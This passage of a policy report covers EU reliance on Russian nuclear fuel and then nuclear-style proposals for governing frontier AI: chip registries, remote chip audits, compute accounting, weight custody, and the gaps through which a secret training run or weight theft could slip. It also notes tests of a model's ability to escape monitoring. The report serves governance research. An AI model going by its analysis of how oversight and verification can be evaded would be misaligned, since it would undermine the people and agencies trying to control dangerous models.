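A VVER operator that buys finished assemblies in a single contract may depend on Russia for the earlier stages too, because the price usually includes the uranium, conversion and enrichment. The Euratom Supply Agency advises companies against bundling supplies like this, but an operator with only one possible fuel maker has little bargaining power.

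### Russian supplies since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 at first led European companies to buy more Russian fuel, to build stocks in case deliveries stopped. EU imports of Russian nuclear fuel rose from 314 to 573 tonnes in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Does record-breaking uranium imports from Russia reveal Europe's continued energy vulnerability?*. Russia's share of conversion rose from 22% to 27% that year.

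The table gives Russian deliveries to EU power companies since then. The 2023 and 2024 figures are from the Supply Agency. The 2025 figures are from World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* (2026), The Northern Miner's *Europe's Russian uranium reliance grows, Sprott says* (2026) and S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026).

| Russian supplies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
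|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 3,420 tonnes (23%) | 2,185 tonnes (16%) | 2,346 tonnes (16%) |
| Conversion | 3,543 tonnes (27%) | 2,977 tonnes (22%) | 24% |
| Enrichment | 4.647 million SWU (37.9%) | 2.450 million SWU (23.6%) | 2.735 million SWU (22.6%) |

Russian enrichment increased by about 12% in 2025, but its share fell because EU companies bought more enrichment overall. Dividing the Russian deliveries by their share gives the total:

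2.735 million ÷ 0.226 = about 12.1 million SWU

The total for 2024 was 10.4 million SWU, so the market grew by about 16%, faster than Russian sales. Power companies were still building up stocks by buying more material than they loaded into reactors.

EU plants raised their deliveries from 6.654 million to 8.844 million SWU and their share from 64% to 72.9%. Most of that gain of about nine percentage points came from the remaining foreign suppliers, whose share fell from 12.5% to about 4.5%, while Russia's share fell by only one point. The big drop in Russian enrichment happened in 2024 and mostly held in 2025.

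The uranium figures don't include the EU's indirect dependence on Russia. Kazakhstan supplied 24% of the EU's natural uranium in 2024, and the preferred route to Europe is by rail through Russia to the port of St Petersburg. Rosatom also owns shares in several Kazakh mines, which together produced about 37% of the country's uranium in 2021. Haneklaus and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Russia could control Central Asian exports by closing the route, because companies can also ship uranium across the Caspian Sea, although that route is more complicated and rarely used.

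The dependence on finished fuel is concentrated in a few countries. The EU imported nearly €1.9 billion worth of Russian nuclear fuel between the invasion and the end of 2025, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Dependency is not just about gas and oil*. The Czech Republic bought about two-fifths of it, followed by Slovakia and Hungary. In 2024 the EU paid Russia about €22 billion for energy, of which only €700 million was for nuclear fuel. If the EU stopped buying the fuel, Russia would lose little revenue, but some power companies might have to close a reactor.

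### The jump in early 2026

The EU imported €163.5 million of Russian enriched uranium between January and April 2026, nearly eight times the €20.7 million it imported in the same period a year earlier. Russian state media presented the increase as proof that Europe could not do without Russia.

The comparison is misleading because companies order enriched uranium in large, infrequent deliveries. April accounted for about 55% of the total, and France for about 86% of April's imports:

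€163.5 million × 0.55 × 0.86 = about €77 million

French imports in a single month made up nearly half of the four-month figure. The low figure for early 2025 was also unrepresentative, since Russian deliveries rose over that year as a whole. Alexander Uvarov, who runs a nuclear think tank in Moscow, told S&P Global that the jump looked like a temporary anomaly.

French customs figures show Russia's share of enriched uranium imports falling from 67% in 2022 to 24% in 2024, according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet citing Le Monde. The share was 39% in 2025. These percentages leave out the uranium that France enriches at home, so they overstate how much its reactors depend on Russia. Still, a lack of alternatives doesn't easily explain why France keeps buying from Russia, since it has one of the world's four large enrichment companies.

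### New fuel, larger stocks and more enrichment

The most important progress since 2022 has been in VVER fuel. Bulgaria loaded fuel from the American company Westinghouse into a VVER-1000 at Kozloduy in May 2024, a month after its regulator gave permission. Finland loaded Westinghouse fuel into a VVER-440 at Loviisa that August. By the end of 2025 every EU company with VVERs had a contract with a non-Russian fuel supplier.

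Fuel arrives some time after a contract is signed, though. Hungary expects its first deliveries from the French company Framatome in 2027 and from Westinghouse in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome signs VVER-440 fuel agreement with EU utilities*.

Framatome leads a project, with an EU grant of about €10 million, to develop its own VVER fuel. It has also set up a joint venture with TVEL, Rosatom's fuel subsidiary, to make fuel under a Russian licence and with Russian technical help, according to RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*. Licensed production is quicker because the design already works, and it moves manufacturing to Europe. But Russia would still own the design and could withdraw its help.

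Ukraine has gone further and has not needed Russian fuel for several years. Its VVERs run on Westinghouse fuel made with Canadian uranium and enrichment from Urenco. Bellona reports that the British government has guaranteed loans to pay for the enrichment, most recently £210 million in June 2026. Ukraine's experience shows that VVER operators can do without Russian fuel, though most of its reactors are VVER-1000s and most of the EU's are VVER-440s.

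Stocks of uranium and fuel give power companies time to change suppliers. At the end of 2024, EU power companies held uranium in various forms equivalent to nearly 40,000 tonnes of natural uranium. That was enough for more than three reloads on average, and every company had enough for at least one. A company with VVERs also needs finished fuel assemblies in stock, because natural uranium would not help it if its fuel maker stopped deliveries.

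Europe has plenty of enrichment capacity on paper. Orano can produce about 7.5 million SWU a year, and Urenco about 17.9 million, of which 4.3 million is in the United States:

7.5 + 17.9 − 4.3 = about 21 million SWU a year in Europe, including Britain

The Supply Agency estimates that EU reactors will need an average of about 10 million SWU a year over the next decade, but Europe's enrichment plants also have customers elsewhere. Urenco's European plants supply up to 40% of American demand, according to Bellona's *Germany wants independence from Russian nuclear fuel, using Rosatom as a bridge*. That is roughly 5 million SWU a year. American companies will need more non-Russian enrichment when US waivers for Russian uranium end in 2028.

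Orano is expanding its plant at Tricastin, and Urenco is expanding in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Haneklaus and colleagues think full independence from Russian fuel services is possible between 2030 and 2035, if governments stay committed and buyers accept higher prices.

### The restrictions that have not arrived

On 6 May 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap for ending Russian energy imports. It promised trade measures on enriched uranium and restrictions on new supply contracts, but these "never materialized" (de Briant 2026, *Russia's nuclear industry remains the EU's sanctions exception*). The EU has restricted Russian oil and gas but not nuclear fuel.

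EU officials told Reuters in August 2026 that there was little political appetite for proposing a ban soon, and they expected opposition from Slovakia, Hungary and France (Abnett and Crellin, *EU's uncertain stance on Russian nuclear fuel holds back investments*). Britain had banned most imports of Russian uranium that May.

The Commission's position had not changed by December. A spokesperson, Anna-Kaisa Itkonen, told the Russian newspaper Izvestia that work was continuing and gave no further details, according to the Russian state news site Vesti (2026). The Russian radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) reported that the measures still had no dates. A member of the European Parliament told Izvestia that he supported a ban but that operators needed a transition period to prove that alternative fuel was safe.

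Delaying a ban on Russian enrichment also makes it harder to replace. Urenco's chief executive, Boris Schucht, told Reuters that uncertainty was holding back investment in Europe. Russia has large spare capacity, and when the American market closes in 2028 it may offer Europe more enrichment at low prices. A company with a new European plant would then struggle to sell its output. Governments hesitate to impose a ban while they doubt that there is enough other enrichment available, but without one, companies are reluctant to build more capacity.

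But Schucht also thought Western companies could adapt their operations to cover short-term demand if the EU banned Russian supplies. That is plausible for enrichment, since replacing Russia's 2025 deliveries would take about 13% of Europe's existing capacity. It would be harder for conversion, where the Supply Agency warns of significant gaps in Western capacity.

Restricting only new contracts would be easier on power companies but would reduce dependence on Russia more slowly. At the end of 2024, the companies had contracts for at least 83% of the enrichment they needed in each year to 2032, and any of those contracts with Russian suppliers could continue.

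### A weak agency or unwilling governments

One explanation for the dependence is that the Supply Agency couldn't prevent it. The Agency has a staff of 17, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency*. It can refuse a contract, but it can't build an enrichment plant or license a new fuel assembly. Also, a company that sends its own uranium to Russia for enrichment only has to notify the Agency.

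The other explanation is that the Agency had enough power but governments did not want it used. The Lippe-Ems case showed that the Agency could refuse Russian uranium when governments supported a limit. By 2024 the CIS supplied about 42% of the EU's natural uranium, roughly double the share the Agency had tried to enforce in 1994, although no court had taken away the Agency's right to refuse contracts. The Commission can also give the Agency directives, so after 2022 it could probably have told the Agency to reject new contracts for Russian uranium wherever a company had another source.

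For uranium and enrichment, government reluctance better explains the continued dependence on Russia. Russia supplied 22.6% of EU enrichment in 2025, close to the fifth that governments had accepted at Corfu, and France kept buying from Russia despite having its own enrichment plants. Governments have also had the option since 1958 of building common strategic stocks and using the treaty's provisions for common purchase and distribution, but the Euratom Supply Agency was still suggesting in its 2024 report that Euratom consider the stocks and use the provisions.

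The Agency's lack of power matters more for VVER fuel. Refusing a contract would not have protected anyone if the reactor had no other fuel, but governments could have paid for a second fuel design much earlier. The EU's two grants for alternative VVER fuel came in 2023 and 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and were only about €10 million each.

American power companies have no common buyer, and they bought 26% of their enrichment from Russia in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Uranium prices steady as EIA releases annual market report*. The American market is regulated too, since the United States has had its own limits on Russian uranium since 1992, but its share is close enough to Europe's to suggest that a common buyer made little difference to how much Europe bought from Russia.

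## Proposals to govern AI on the nuclear model, 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and some heads of government have proposed controls on AI that borrow from nuclear history. Most of these proposals draw on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not Euratom or the fuel banks. Some would have an international agency inspect AI development, and some would have several governments build advanced AI together. Others would give countries chips or AI models in return for accepting safety rules.

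The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A company makes such a model in a training run, which can occupy a data centre full of specialised chips for months. The computing power used is called compute. The finished model consists of numbers called weights, which anyone who has them can copy like any other file. Governments could try to control the chips, the data centres, the training runs or the weights.

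### An inspection agency

In mid-2023, academics, companies, governments, the UN secretary-general and the Pope supported an "IAEA for AI", but nobody had worked out the details. Belfield tried to supply them in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which appeared publicly in July 2025 and describes four institutions that would build on one another.

Belfield's proposal begins with national regulation. Companies would have to tell their government before starting a training run above a set size, which Belfield put at 10²⁶ calculations, a common threshold at the time. Regulators might later approve each run in advance, audit the data centre and decide whether the company could release the model. A company that refused to comply would not get enough advanced chips for a large run.

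The second institution is an International AI Agency, which would set common standards, check that countries followed them and promote wider access to AI. Like the IAEA, it would check individual companies and sites, whereas a rival proposal would certify whole countries, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Much of the checking could happen remotely. An auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer might mean that a chip was busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Visits to the largest data centres would come later.

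Belfield expected the agency to consist of American allies, without China. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to set up, but its inspections would not cover the main rival of the United States.

### Chips in return for safety rules

Belfield's third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would have the same role as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that followed the agency's rules. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

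A register would record each chip's owner from the factory onwards, and reports from six companies would be enough to start it. Chips could also have built-in controls. Some might need regular electronic permission to keep working, and others might reveal their location by how long they took to respond to a signal.

Belfield thinks the threat of a cut-off would be effective because chips go out of date within a few years, so nobody can stockpile them for long. Low-enriched uranium can be stockpiled for much longer. But older chips still work, so a country that was cut off would fall behind the leaders but keep the AI it already had.

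*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes a similar exchange. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping countries outside the agreement from undermining it. Countries that would otherwise gain little from AI could choose among cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

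O'Keefe also saw a danger that a country given chips and model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Fuel banks have a smaller version of this problem, because a reactor uses up a delivery of fuel in a few years, whereas a copy of the weights lasts indefinitely.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the US government support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing capacity. When American officials offered Euratom cheap uranium in 1958, they similarly hoped to reduce European demand for enrichment plants.

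The United States has also tried to sort countries by how far it trusts them. A rule due to take effect in May 2025 covered the sale of advanced chips and the storage of model weights, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Close allies would face almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes would be barred from buying the chips, and most of the world would be in between. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect.

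### Building advanced AI together

The last institution Belfield proposes is a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. It would buy the newest chips, perhaps exclusively, and carry out the largest training runs at a heavily guarded site in the United States. Members would then use the models online, or the partnership would send the weights to licensed companies and public bodies in each country. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that supplies power stations with low-enriched uranium. The International AI Agency would inspect the licence holders, as the IAEA inspects power stations.

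This proposal resembles Eurodif more than it does the other nuclear arrangements. The foreign partners would pay for part of the plant and receive some of its output, while the host would keep the site and make the decisions. Belfield expects Washington to consult its allies without giving them formal decision rights. The allies would still have more bargaining power than Iran had with France, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea make chips or the machines that produce them.

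Belfield ranked the partnership against a purely private project and a purely American one on seven criteria. In Belfield's own judgement, the partnership came first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The feasibility ranking matters most, because the partnership can't provide the other benefits unless someone creates it.

European proposals for joint development focus more on independence. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. It suggests that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, researchers and data to build competitive models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* takes its name from the European particle physics laboratory, while Tan, Jackson and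 colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, use the shared aircraft manufacturer as their example. All three proposals would give their members better access to AI, but each would also add another frontier developer. They would therefore help with confinement only if the new developer replaced less careful ones or set rules that others followed.

### No AI version of Euratom or a fuel bank

No known published proposal develops an AI version of Euratom's ownership rule or of a fuel bank. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and mentions neither Euratom nor fuel banks. It notes that some researchers have revived the 1946 idea of an international monopoly. Belfield mentions Eisenhower's plan for a "nuclear bank" in a footnote, as a parallel to the partnership rather than as a separate reserve.

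The table compares Belfield's four institutions with Chips for Peace:

| Proposal | What it would control | Who would own or license it | What non-developers would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Large training runs, data centres and model releases | Companies own, governments license | Nothing specific |
| International AI Agency | The same, through common standards | Companies own, governments license and the agency checks | Help with skills and computing, and joint projects |
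| Secure Chips Agreement | The most advanced chips | Buyers own, exporting countries approve sales | Chips, if they follow the rules |
| Allied partnership | Chips, training runs and weights | The partnership buys the chips and licenses the models | Access for members, nothing settled for others |
| Chips for Peace | Chips, cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models | Companies own, each member state regulates | A choice of model access, computing capacity, training or cash |

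The EU has come closest to common ownership with its planned "AI gigafactories", which are very large data centres. According to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?*, an EU regulation lets the Union pay up to 17% of the cost of building the computing infrastructure in return for a proportional ownership stake. Participating states must at least match the Union's share, so private partners would pay at most 66% if the Union paid the full 17%. Euratom, by contrast, owns the nuclear material but none of the plants. The gigafactories are also meant to increase computing capacity in Europe, not to confine a hazard.

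Europe has already experienced something like a fuel cut-off. On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US export-control decision. The Dutch government confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had abruptly lost access because of a domestic American decision that Europe had no say in and could not appeal (Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*). It added that all users had lost access, not only foreigners.

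Four days after the cut-off, two Dutch members of parliament proposed a motion stating that access to AI must not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions (Klos and Dassen, 2026, *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*). They asked their government to work with European partners on the computing power, research and talent needed to develop frontier models. The Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026) records that France and the Netherlands also wanted European action on developing and getting access to frontier models. Fuel banks are meant to reduce the need for countries to respond to supply risks by developing their own capacity.

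### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the fullest case against the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They first argue that AI has uses in nearly every industry, whereas nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy and nuclear technology's most important political use is in weapons. Tight controls on AI would therefore restrict a great deal of harmless activity.

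Supporters of controls reply that they would not restrict most AI. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, and O'Keefe would exempt any model without dangerous capabilities. This answer is good as long as the dangerous models are few and expensive to make. But O'Keefe accepts that chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them gives up more of their benefits.

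Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an ingredient that a few suppliers can withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced chips to China. Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better methods let developers do more with less computing power.

Belfield's best reply is that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer companies make them. Many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the listed goods are equipment and materials that also have ordinary uses, and enrichment itself has very few operators. Having few sellers makes it easier to agree on a cut-off, but it doesn't stop buyers from finding ways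 to need fewer chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, weakened the link between capability and large data centres.

Private companies, not governments, develop most frontier AI, and they have commercial reasons to spread it widely. Critics see this as a major difference from the early nuclear programmes. O'Keefe thinks the difference may help, because a government will probably regulate a company more strictly than its own military project. Euratom's history supports this view. The Commission could punish companies that broke the inspection rules, but it never gained control over the French weapons programme.

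Copying is a harder problem, because a thief who takes a model's weights leaves the original in place and the owner cannot get the copy back. Belfield replies that training still needs chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can monitor much as they monitor an enrichment plant. Such monitoring works before the model exists, but inspecting the data centre can't undo the publication or theft of the weights. Urenco had the same difficulty after Khan copied its centrifuge designs. When Belfield wrote, no AI company's security was likely to stop organised criminals, let alone a capable foreign government.

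Many of the works in Hatz's review doubt that inspectors could verify an AI agreement. Software changes quickly, and chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. O'Keefe also admits that nobody knows whether verification is possible at an acceptable cost. Baker (2023), one of the more hopeful works, argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early. A later article in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggests giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for new technology. Such access would be useful but would expose trade secrets and perhaps military ones. Fear of industrial espionage was a main reason Euratom resisted IAEA inspectors for years before the 1973 agreement.

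Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Hatz defends the nuclear comparison more modestly, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear policies that failed, or that would fail for AI, without copying the ones that worked.

### What governments have agreed

Critics also doubted that governments agreed enough about the danger. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejected the nuclear model even though it praised the IAEA's inspection record. Belfield replied that the main governments already saw frontier AI as a possible security threat, and that testing AI models would provide better evidence.

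Political support grew in 2026. In July, all UN members were invited to their first meeting devoted to AI governance (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). In September, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The heads of major AI companies also asked the UN for regulation (Slashdot, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

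The most specific government text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission supported. They asked for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), they also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI reached agreed levels of capability. Countries in every region would get access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations, which would help them judge a model's risks but would not guarantee that they could use the model.

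The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body. However, leaders and their aides described the United States as reluctant to address the risks (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Without the United States, the other governments could set standards for models sold in their countries but could not inspect most of the places where companies train models.

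In October, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. A month later, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) reaffirmed a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available.

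By early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have joined an international AI inspection agency, a Secure Chips Agreement or a scheme that guarantees access to AI in return for restraint. The United States has had export controls on advanced chips since October 2022, and several allies cooperate with it, but the controls do not guarantee chips to every country that follows agreed safety rules.

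## Testing an ownership rule and an access guarantee for dangerous AI

Nobody is known to have published a plan for an AI version of Euratom or of a fuel bank, so this section tests the idea with a thought experiment based on the nuclear record. Figures without a named source are illustrative assumptions.

In the scheme, a group of governments sets up a common body to control only those models that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. All other models stay under ordinary property law, as natural uranium does under the Euratom Treaty. The body owns the weights of the dangerous models, and its inspectors account for the compute used to produce them. It also runs a reserve for countries whose supplier has cut them off.

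### Deciding which models are dangerous

Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% uranium-235, and a laboratory can measure that share in a small sample. AI models have no equivalent measure, so testers have to find out what a model can do, and the answer may change with further training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Claude models did almost equally well at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. A harmless model could therefore become dangerous without being retrained from scratch, and testers would have to test it again after each round of changes.

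A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress defined dangerous AI by the harm it might cause. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would have to forecast that harm before any occurred, and the company could dispute the forecast. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

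The scheme instead covers a model once a panel of independent testers finds that it gives substantial help with either kind of attack, and the model stays covered until a later test clears it. Testing models would be slower and more open to argument than measuring uranium.

### What owning the weights would add

Suppose the common body gets title to a model's weights as soon as the panel rules against the model, much as the Community comes to own plutonium when it forms in a reactor. The developer keeps the right to use the model and sell access to it.

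Holding title to the weights would help the common body in a few situations. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors couldn't sell the weights to the highest bidder. If a foreign company bought the developer, it would not automatically get the weights. And if an employee left with a copy and started a business in another member state, the common body could sue as the owner. Euratom gets much the same modest advantages from its title.

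Legal ownership does little about a copy that nobody has noticed. A good inventory will reveal missing plutonium, but it won't show that someone has copied a file, because the original is still there. Even if the owner finds the thief and wins in court, nobody can be sure that the thief has handed over or deleted every copy.

The thief would not have to keep the developer's safeguards either. Anthropic sells two versions of one model, and *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable is a little like the "denatured" fuel of the 1946 plan. But running stolen weights without their safeguards would probably take far less than the enrichment plant needed to turn low-enriched uranium into weapons material.

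Ownership would also be hard to apply to models derived from a covered one. A company can train a new model on an existing model's answers (distillation). Only text leaves the data centre, and the company may have paid for it. Nobody could say what fraction of the new model came from the old one, so the common body would have to test the new model separately.

An AI scheme could avoid Euratom's unlimited right of use by following Monnet's original idea of a lease. If the right to use a dangerous model expired every year, the common body could change the terms at each renewal. But a regulator can issue licences that expire without owning anything, so this supports short licences more than common ownership.

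### Why custody matters more

Custody means control over the computers that hold the weights. Under a custody rule, every copy of a dangerous model would stay in a few guarded data centres, and users would send their questions over a network, so they could use the model without possessing it. This is closer to the internationally run plants of the 1946 plan than to Euratom.

Guards can't see someone copy a file, but they can limit how much data leaves the building. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 million megabytes, and the data centre sends its customers 1,000 answers a second of 0.004 megabytes each. It then needs an outgoing connection of only 4 megabytes a second:

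2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

A thief would have to use the whole connection for nearly six days, and customers would notice that they were getting no answers. If the thief hid the theft in 1% of the traffic, it would take about 580 days, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a storage device, and a thief might compress the weights, so physical searches and background checks would still matter. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, whose highest level is meant to withstand attacks by states. Developers might object that their researchers need direct access to the weights every day. Moving all that research into a building run by someone else would be slow and expensive.

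A more practical version would leave the weights in the developer's own data centre and put inspectors there. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a voluntary arrangement of this sort. The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Euratom's inspectors have a legal right of entry that a court can enforce, but evaluators invited by a company may have to leave if it withdraws the invitation.

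### Counting compute

Inspectors can't count copies of a model that they don't know about, but they can try to account for the compute used to train it. Compute is closer to separative work than to fissile material, though proposals often treat it as the counterpart of the latter. Chips correspond to centrifuges, and the weights correspond to the enriched uranium.

Separative work is a more stable measure than compute. A given number of SWU produces the same enriched uranium in 2026 as it did in 1958, while a given amount of compute produces a better model each year because developers find better training methods.

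In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the common threshold. A rule based only on that threshold would have missed them.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may still have used more than 10²⁶. He guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer methods could produce a model of the same level with about a third of that.

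Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly such savings accumulate. They put many test results on a single scale of capability and compared models' scores with the compute used to train them. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If C is the compute needed today and g is the yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed after t years is:

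C ÷ gᵗ

The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today. The threefold rate is an older estimate from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Ho and colleagues found the ninefold rate when they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods.

| Years from now | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold | Ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
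| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could reproduce the model after three years with 1/216 of the compute. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would be far too high to cover it. Even a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ today would fall below the threshold in about seven months.

This would leave inspectors with far fewer chips to find. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can do in training, and the run lasts 90 days. Today's run would need about 32,000 chips, which fill a large data centre. In three years the same result would take about 150, which could fit in an ordinary office building.

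Chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. Combined with the sixfold gain, that would reduce the cost of a $100 million run to about $210,000 after three years.

These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range for the yearly gain of 1 (no improvement) to 50. They estimated the effect of compute from only three families of models and assumed that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small runs. If so, the compute needed would fall more slowly as the runs got smaller, and 150 chips might not be enough. But even the threefold rate would reduce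 the requirement to about 1,200 chips.

### How accurate the accounts would have to be

Measurement error is already a problem at large plutonium plants and would be a bigger one for compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that computing power equal to about 16 million H100 chips was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so inspecting only those three companies would leave most of the total unchecked.

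Suppose inspectors could account for the 16 million chips to within 0.1%. The 16,000 chips they could miss would be enough today to complete half of a 10²⁶-calculation training run in 90 days. In three years, at the sixfold rate, those chips would be enough for more than a hundred runs in the same time, each producing an equally capable model.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system of records very close to Euratom's. Each company would keep a database of all its computing jobs and the chip-hours each one used, and auditors would check the entries. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That may be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to check how much of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable, but it is too imprecise to rule out one secret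 run. At a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, almost enough for two runs of 10²⁶ calculations at once.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold. At the sixfold rate, it would have to fall to 10²⁵ after about 15 months. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has already objected to a proposed threshold at that level because it could burden smaller developers. He estimated that it was about 100 times below the compute of leading models. His objection would get stronger with each reduction, because the rule would cover more universities and small companies whose models pose no danger.

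Compute accounts are therefore most useful for finding the largest developers, who are usually the first to create a new capability. Testers would then decide which of their models were dangerous. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic also prefers to combine several measures, including tests of a finished model's capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring. These measures wouldn't reliably find a small developer that reproduced a dangerous model a few years later. The scheme could allow time to develop better defences, but it couldn't confine a capability permanently, whereas uranium controls have at least some chance of lasting confinement.

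### Who gets restricted models now

Anthropic already controls access to a model with dangerous abilities. In June 2026 it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. It released Mythos 5.1 only through its trusted access programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in both fields.

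This arrangement resembles supplying low-enriched fuel to ordinary customers while keeping tighter control over material closer to weapons grade. It contains the hazard while still letting most people benefit from the model. The company can also run it well because it knows the model and can immediately stop serving a customer.

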